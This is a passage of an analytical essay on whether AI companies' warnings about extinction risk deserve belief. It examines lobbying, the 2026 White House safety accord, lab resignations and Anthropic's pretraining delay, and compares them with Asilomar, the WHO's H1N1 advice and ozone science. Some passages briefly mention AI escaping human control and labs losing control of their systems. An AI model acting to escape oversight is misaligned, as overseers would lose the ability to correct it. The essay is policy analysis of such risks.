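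A company that used warnings to capture regulators would be expected to lobby for demanding rules that its rivals could not meet. OpenAI mostly tried to avoid state rules. Anthropic's lobbying matched its warnings more closely, but the laws it supported were mild. One of them, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Someone could support that law as a first step because they thought AI might kill everyone, or merely because they wanted to look responsible.

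AI executives and investors have also spent heavily to prevent regulation, which should weigh against officials' fear that AI companies are buying it. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to oppose what they considered excessive AI regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026.

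Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones, is a possible route to capture because a company can campaign for a national safety law and benefit mainly from the cancellation of state laws. The Senate removed the ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, but the idea returned. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that combined federal safety requirements with a three-year override. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft went further on both safety and pre-emption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state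 AI laws. Whether such a bargain serves the companies depends on how strict the federal rules are compared with the state rules they replace.

### How stories about risk reach lawmakers

Companies could also influence policy without lobbying for particular bills, by changing what officials think AI policy is about. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that talk of superintelligence is "a strategy for power" that helps companies escape democratic oversight. His evidence includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order mentioned discrimination and workers' rights, but imposed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, who had to share technical information with the government.

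That would be an odd result for a company trying to escape oversight. O'Sullivan argues more persuasively that protections against present harms were weaker, although he does not show that they would have been stronger if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. President Trump revoked the whole order, including the duties on large models, on his first day back in office.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) also argue that extinction warnings have begun to shape policy. They mention Ursula von der Leyen's speech to the European Parliament, Yoshua Bengio's appointment to help lead work on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. These examples show that people who give the warnings have access to politicians, but SB 1047 failed. They mainly reviewed 81 academic articles on existential risk from AI, many of which made bold claims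 with little support. Such a review can't measure the warnings' effect on legislation.

Bareis and colleagues seem mistaken in one example, where they write that Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Vance went to Paris to argue against that agenda, and Andreessen has spent years attacking it.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; Andreessen's case for faster technological progress; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms. They argue that stories presenting AI's future as inevitable leave governments with fewer options. People who fear extinction want central control and people who want acceleration reject regulation, while some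 critics of present harms doubt that reform can work.

This account of the manifestos is plausible, but Oldenburg and Papyshev chose only one text for each group and did not trace the texts' ideas into any law. The bills before Congress in September 2026 were more varied than their account would suggest. Legislators had proposed published safety plans, government testing, power to block models and a compulsory "kill switch", and most of the bills had sponsors from both parties.

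The best test of whether stories influence legislators is an experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, published in 2023. With a think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. Stories and expert information both made legislators noticeably more likely to follow links or sign up for an event, and worked about equally well. These responses don't show how legislators would vote, and because every email came from the same think tank, the experiment can't show whether they would have discounted the same story from a company that sells AI.

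### Disbelief and distrust in September 2026

In mid-September 2026, Amodei gave officials a new reason for suspicion when he called on leading companies to slow down and asked the government to exempt them from antitrust law so they could discuss how. Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea.

President Trump rejected the danger itself. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought fears of extinction were overstated. He also argued that America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium, an objection that would apply even if the fears were justified.

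Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still led the president's council of science advisers, mostly attacked the remedy. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies they could simply "agree not to build it" if they didn't want superintelligence. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to replacing product liability with an approval process. In a Bloomberg interview, which 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026) reported in Chinese, he complained that the companies seemed to be bargaining over a basic duty to make their products safe. Yet he thought transparency and audit standards were a good idea if the auditors were truly independent.

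Sacks was right to be wary of the antitrust request, because companies that agree to produce less can raise prices, and the largest ones would benefit most. But a company that sincerely feared disaster would also want an agreement, because slowing down alone might only let a less careful rival take the lead. Since both self-interested and sincere companies would make the request, it is weak evidence about Amodei's motives. Sacks's advice to "agree not to build it" also ignores the problem that antitrust law might forbid competitors from making such an agreement. The government could allow safety talks while reducing the risk of a cartel by having officials attend and banning discussion of prices.

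Commentators on the left and the right shared the suspicion. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, argued that Anthropic could not afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue kept growing very fast. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), published in the left-wing New Republic, called Trump a fool for opposing regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. People can therefore distrust the companies and still want stricter rules than the companies propose.

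Several senators held some version of that view. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, wanted strong federal standards with independent testing and opposed overriding state laws with weak federal ones. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a bill that would make the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that they pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Government testing suits officials who distrust the companies because it gives them evidence to rely on instead of the companies' word. British officials, for example, checked and confirmed the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported that December. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out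 its own rules first, with Congress perhaps writing some of them into law later.

Politicians' public statements don't always reflect what they believe. Three months after his Paris speech, Vance told The New York Times that he worried about AI and had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. He didn't know whether America could pause AI development, because China might continue.

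Surveys could help show whether policymakers doubt the warnings themselves or distrust the people who give them, but there are very few. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed American local officials in 2022 and 2023 and found them worried about surveillance, misinformation and political polarization. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials do not write national safety laws, however, and the researchers did not ask them whether they thought AI companies were sincere. No one seems to have published a survey of members of Congress that included that question, so claims about why "Washington" distrusts the warnings rest on a few dozen quotations.

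### What the White House meeting decided

Trump and Johnson met the heads of the main AI companies on 29 September. That morning Trump had promised that he would "never stifle" the technology. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) contrasts this promise with the calls for caution from Amodei, Musk and Altman, and notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down the danger. The industry's leaders disagreed, so the president could not simply take their advice.

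Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes four voluntary steps. The companies promised, among other things, to adopt "robust internal controls", work with an independent auditor who would assess them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. The accord acknowledged that over time it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws".

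Trump called the voluntary accord with AI leaders on AI standards "morally binding", which means that no court can enforce it. He told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Amodei was less satisfied, saying that the risks were "very real" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion".

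The accord looks like the weak form of capture. The companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before, and they face no penalty if they stop. The accord does not block startups, which did not sign it and are not bound by it. Officials had spent years warning that AI companies wanted to write their own rules, but then left those companies to police themselves. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only robust liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

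Congress did not fill the gap that autumn. On the day of the meeting, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations between the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled and that committee action was unlikely before the November election. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) describes how a Republican objection blocked another bill, from Senator Mark Warner. Cruz said he was frustrated and still wanted a bill, so the delay had more to do with disagreement over the bill's contents than with disbelief in the warnings.

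The companies and the chairs of Trump's AI task force met on 3 December and set dates for all four of the accord's goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the same six companies, but names SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in xAI's place. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews.

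Sacks's condition, that the auditors be truly independent, is hard to meet if each company hires its own. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For some factories, they had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second team. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

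Government testers could check the companies' auditors, but they need independence too. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's supposedly independent AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two months earlier, the president had called the danger a hoax.

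## Warnings from people who gain nothing or give something up

Independence adds as much credibility to a warning about a technology as it does to an audit. Some speakers are independent because they never worked for the seller, and others become more believable by giving something up. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists gave up some of their own experiments. People who worry about AI still treat the conference that followed, held at Asilomar in 1975, as a model, and the Future of Life Institute held a 2017 conference on AI at the same site.

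### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and called Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out, so he put off the experiment.

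Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found an easy way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do what Berg had decided not to do. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in Science asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

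In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more tightly sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous would have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines, which bound the scientists it funded.

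The warning was easy to believe because the people giving it understood the experiments and wanted to do them. A biologist who thought the danger was imaginary had little reason to delay his own work and invite regulation. But the signatories gave up only a limited amount of work. The pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, and nobody fell behind a rival because everyone stopped. The signatories could not be sure that everyone would stop when they published the letter, so their decision to publish is better evidence of their sincerity than the pause itself.

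Some of them also had commercial prospects. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and the licences eventually earned about $255 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Scientists who are cautious about a technology can still get rich from it. This doesn't show that the letter was insincere, since public fear of gene splicing was unlikely to help sell licences.

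Critics at the time objected more to who made the decisions. The organizers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, argued in an open letter that researchers who wanted to do the experiments should not set the rules. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed the moratorium and then lifted it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied the question. The panel let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions.

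Some signatories came to regret the letter. Watson soon called the dangers imaginary, and Cohen complained in 1977 that people were treating the scientists' caution as proof of a hazard that nobody had demonstrated. No gene-splicing experiment has caused the kind of outbreak the signatories feared, and the National Institutes of Health began relaxing its rules within three years. It is hard to say how much the precautions contributed to this safety record. The biologists' sacrifice was good evidence that they were worried, but much weaker evidence that the danger was real.

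Berg was still defending Asilomar in a 2008 essay in Nature. He argued that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because once company scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". By that standard it is already too late for AI, since companies train nearly all the most capable models.

### Flu advisers with undisclosed ties

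The World Health Organization (WHO) had the opposite experience when it declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza in June 2009. The declaration was worth a lot of money because some governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine if the WHO declared a pandemic. Many had also stockpiled antiviral drugs, mainly Roche's Tamiflu and GlaxoSmithKline's Relenza.

The pandemic turned out milder than officials had feared, and some European politicians were already calling it a fake when the BMJ, a British medical journal, published an investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter in June 2010. They found that three scientists who had helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic vaccines and antivirals had done paid work for Roche or GlaxoSmithKline. The scientists had declared such work elsewhere, but the WHO had not mentioned it in the guidance. The WHO was also withholding the names of most of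 the experts who had advised it on declaring the pandemic. WHO officials said this was to protect the experts from outside pressure, but it meant the public could not check whether drug companies were paying them.

The WHO asked a committee of outside experts to review its conduct. The chair, Harvey Fineberg, had co-written the study of the 1976 swine flu campaign. The committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance and no sign that commercial interests had influenced the decisions. But it criticized the WHO for withholding the advisers' names, for weak procedures on conflicts of interest, and for describing pandemics inconsistently. Shortly before the declaration, WHO staff had removed a web page's reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", which looked to critics like loosening the definition of a pandemic.

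The review found no evidence of influence, but that doesn't prove there was none, especially since the WHO had commissioned it. The pandemic was real. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, and a 2012 study estimated the true number at around 284,000. Later evidence gave less support to the advice on drugs. A 2014 Cochrane review of the full trial data found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and it found no good evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital.

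The biologists were widely believed about a danger that never appeared, while many people distrusted the WHO about a disease that killed hundreds of thousands. The WHO could easily have avoided much of that suspicion by publishing its advisers' interests in 2004. It could also have chosen advisers who had none, though that is harder because companies tend to hire the people who know most about a disease.

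### Three resignations

AI has the same problem, since many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them. Those who want to warn the public without this conflict of interest usually resign first.

| Who left | What it cost | What he disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | The end of a senior job, at 75 | That he now expected general AI much sooner |
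| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | The risk of losing shares worth about $2 million | Terms that OpenAI used to keep former staff from criticizing it |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | His Anthropic shares, probably worth millions | What people inside the labs believe, but no documents or incidents |

Hinton gave up the least. He was old enough to retire, said his age was one reason for leaving, and had already made money when Google bought his company in 2013. He also praised Google's conduct when he left, so he had no complaint about his employer. His resignation mattered because he no longer had to consider how his remarks would affect Google.

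Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Alexander writes that this "could have cost him" $2 million. It didn't, because journalists reported on the agreements and OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former employees had already earned. His refusal is still just as strong as evidence, because he expected to lose the money when he made it. He also gave the public specific information, and within weeks OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. It could hardly have done that in response to a general warning about superintelligence.

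Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, quotes his explanation: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic’s valuation." The timing is informative because someone who was merely tired of the job could have waited two months, kept the shares, and given the same warning. But Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about four months, according to Axios, and had spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. Any OpenAI shares he kept would still give him a financial interest in how investors value AI.

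The main complaint about Coxon was that he offered no specifics. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) credited him for giving up the shares but pointed out that he had named no dangerous project, shared no emails and proposed no law. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She also quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing that wasn't public.

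The complaint is fair if a warning is meant to help regulators fix something. It is a weaker reason to disbelieve Coxon, because his central claim was about what his colleagues think, and they could confirm or deny it. Several confirmed it under their own names. Besides Evan Hubinger, Lichtenberg mentions the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Forlini also suggests that Coxon's vagueness may make it easier for others to speak, since they won't feel obliged to produce proof.

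Leaving also made it much easier for Coxon to contradict his former employer. Nate Soares recounts in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Dario Amodei told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this account almost immediately.

Many people who leave a lab over safety give up less. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also left that month and founded a company to build superintelligence. Amodei and his co-founders had left OpenAI to start Anthropic. They may all have been sincere, but a researcher who moves from one lab to another still gains if investors think AI is powerful, so these departures are better evidence about OpenAI than about the risks of AI.

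### Leave or stay

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio wrote an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), asking researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work to follow Coxon. He admitted that he had once told himself the risks were remote because he wanted to keep doing research he loved, and suggested that they might be doing the same. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

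Bengio conceded that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. Others argue more strongly for staying, because if the people who care most about safety leave, the company loses its internal critics and keeps building. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent years studying AI risk at a grant-making foundation, took a job helping to shape Claude's character, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) rejects the strategy as a whole, but first lists further arguments for it, including that commercial success brings influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably pushed its competitors to improve some of their safety practices.

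Amodei (2026) describes how that pressure works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies "almost without fail" become interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. The mechanism is plausible, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that people who want to work at Anthropic know which reasons will please it, so they may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

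The dispute grew that autumn under the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Scott Alexander wrote an essay against making this the main strategy. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, describes the alternative that Alexander wanted to keep open. The more careful companies would build powerful AI as far ahead of the others as they could, then use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thought this amounted to the same plan favoured by people who simply want America to win.

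A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, used hypothetical numbers to illustrate the argument for staying. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company builds superintelligence first, but 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. But the comparison assumes somebody will build it just as fast either way. If resignations made governments slow everyone down, the chance might rise above 80%, and leaving would be the better choice. The disagreement is largely about whether resignations change what governments do.

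*Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says in one heading that quitting while raising the alarm "Obviously Works". It does get attention. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", but Congress passed no safety law that autumn. Earlier resignations had even less effect. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his post drew about a million views but no comparable response in Congress.

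In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to help develop the means to slow automated AI development. They risked little by signing, since they did not ask their own employers to stop and so many senior colleagues had signed that reprisals were unlikely. But unlike former employees, whose knowledge soon goes out of date, they could still see the latest models.

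Benton left Anthropic for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, where he may be able to see inside several companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He says many of his former colleagues are terrified but feel trapped in the race.

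### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He argued that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

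Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, responded the next day. According to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the group's model implied that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research can keep producing better methods during the six weeks, so the delayed model will probably be better when it is trained.

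Lifland was more positive about a second promise. Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland's group estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up while AI took over more of its research. The wait is shorter than the six-week delay, but it applies to every new model, so its effects add up. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thought even this was feeble. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90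 kilometres an hour to 85.

These estimates depend on a model of something that has never happened. Lifland's group also wants AI companies to pause as soon as possible, so it may be inclined to find small measures inadequate. Still, even if the delay were five times as long as the estimated two to three days, it would do little by itself to prevent a catastrophe.

Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things, though. Amodei compared the delay with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, which is a rough measure of what the company gives up by delaying. Lifland estimated how much the delay helps everyone else. A company could make a real sacrifice that achieves almost nothing, so someone deciding whether Amodei believes his warnings should look at the size of the sacrifice.

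It is hard to establish what Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared Amodei's paragraph on LessWrong, where a reader asked how anyone could tell the delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. Anthropic might have been planning to spend those weeks refining models it had already pretrained. It was also short of computing power, and could use whatever the delay freed up to serve paying customers. Another reader replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside the company would expose it.

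There is some better evidence that the delay was real. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already described such a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement could make it liable to investors. This was probably the same delay that Amodei announced, in which case careful investors already knew about it.

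*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. At the company's offering price, that rise would be worth about $105 billion. The delay can't be credited with all of it, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and share prices move for many other reasons. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that the delay was an expensive sacrifice.

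Anthropic's reassignment of staff may be a better sign. Nolan also reports that the company had indefinitely moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those people are scarce, and Anthropic can't recover their time the way it can restart a training run. However, a company whose customers worry about security might make some of these transfers for business reasons.

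### How large a sacrifice has to be

Someone who does not believe in the danger might still make the same sacrifice if what they get in return is worth more than what they give up. Suppose a pause would earn a company goodwill from customers, recruits and officials worth $2 billion. If the pause costs $1 billion, even a company that thinks the danger is nonsense will pause, so listeners learn nothing from it. If it costs $3 billion, only a company that values the extra safety at more than $1 billion will pause. If it costs $500 billion, perhaps no company will, however worried it is, so listeners can infer very little from the absence of such a pause.

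Anthropic had a lot of goodwill to gain in November. Nolan describes more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. The company may have gained more by answering such critics than it lost through a six-week delay, in which case the delay is little evidence of what Amodei believes.

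Holding back Claude Mythos was probably a stronger signal. In October Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he said the company had models of this class from February but did not make them generally available until June, and had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic also gained publicity from the restriction, so even here the net cost is uncertain. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into it.

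The same reasoning favours Coxon, who gave up his shares when he had only a small chance of becoming famous. Leike's post in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views and Sharma's only about a million, so a junior researcher could not have expected much attention. Forlini counted more than 150 million views of Coxon's post, and a cynic might say that fame was worth more to him than the shares, but he had to decide before he knew how people would react.

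Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has proposed a pause in which a company would give up more. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a lab that announces it has stopped all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research too, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If other companies don't follow, it resumes. Berg's letter worked in much the same way. The biologists stopped first, asked everyone else to join them, and proposed a meeting to decide what came next. Irving admits that a company would find it hard to judge whether its rivals were really responding. The biologists had an easier task because they could see one another's published results and had no shareholders.

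### Interests outside the companies

People who have never worked for an AI company, or no longer do, can still gain from warning about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and the nonprofit that Soares leads depends on donors who take the danger seriously. Benton called for more independent assessments of AI companies just before joining an organization that carries them out. Newspapers and television programmes look for people who make alarming predictions, and go back to those who do.

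Bengio has more at stake than most. AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build trustworthy AI, had received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. In his letter to researchers, he wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more but lacked time "and people like you", so his appeal for them to leave their jobs was also an attempt to recruit them. He believes LawZero can build a safer kind of AI. Like Amodei, he warns of a danger and offers his own organization as part of the answer.

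Unlike Anthropic, LawZero has no shareholders, and Bengio cannot sell a stake in it for billions of dollars. His interest is also easier to allow for than Anthropic's, because a nonprofit that exists to prevent a danger clearly benefits when people fear that danger, whereas nobody is sure whether fear helps or hurts an AI company overall.

Critics of the companies can also be their investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the March 2023 letter. He had also led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021. His investment was public knowledge, and Bengio described LawZero's funding in the letter that asked researchers to quit. By contrast, readers of the WHO's flu guidance learned who had been paying its authors only six years later, from journalists.

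## Warnings that outsiders can check

A speaker's finances matter less when other people can test the claim. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gas in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. They had nothing to sell, but governments eventually acted on the warning mainly because it described a process that other scientists could look for. AI companies can also make their warnings easier to check, though some dangers are hard to prove without spreading them.

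### Ozone

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what became of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Manufacturers liked CFCs because they react with almost nothing. Molina and Rowland pointed out in Nature that, for the same reason, almost nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them. CFCs drift upwards for decades until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then takes part in two reactions:

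Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys a molecule of ozone (O₃), which shields life on the surface from ultraviolet light. The second frees the chlorine atom to react with more ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

This gave other scientists several ways to prove them wrong. Someone might have found a process near the ground that removed CFCs, or found no chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere. Instead, researchers detected CFCs in the stratosphere in 1975 and ClO in 1976.

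CFC manufacturers objected that the theory of ozone depletion was unproven. DuPont, the largest of them, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health. The promise was easy to make while DuPont could dispute what counted as credible, but it did commit the company to changing its position under some condition.

The size of the danger was much less certain than the mechanism. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. As chemists measured the reactions more accurately, the academy raised its estimate to about 16% in 1979 and then lowered it to between 2% and 4% by 1984. The academy was right to publish each revision, but the lower figures gave manufacturers a reason to wait.

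In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had recorded the low readings, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. NASA's scientists confirmed the loss when they went back to the data.

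Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, but they did not foresee where the worst damage would occur. Their second reaction needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce over Antarctica in spring, so chemists had to look for other reactions. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of icy clouds there and turn into more destructive forms. In September 1987 a research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and measured a sharp fall in ozone just where chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose.

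Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that month, before anyone had published the aircraft's measurements. They agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and to review the science at least every four years. The reviews allowed them to act on an imperfect estimate and correct it later. In 1990 they decided to phase out CFCs.

DuPont held out a little longer. In early March 1988, three senators reminded its chairman of the 1974 promise, and he replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, an international panel reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere too, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company also hoped to sell substitutes, so the evidence was probably not its only reason.

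### The climate panel's words and numbers

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess published research. Its authors, most of whom are unpaid, use fixed terms for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Extremely likely | At least 95% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
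| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates its confidence in a finding by the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, and it rates the finding's likelihood separately. Because the likelihood terms keep roughly the same meaning from report to report, readers can see that the panel has grown surer. It judged in 2001 that people had "likely" caused most of the recent warming, and raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013.

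Some readers still misunderstand the panel's probability terms. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that volunteers read them as closer to fifty-fifty than the panel intended, even when they could consult the definitions. Printing the numbers beside each term helped.

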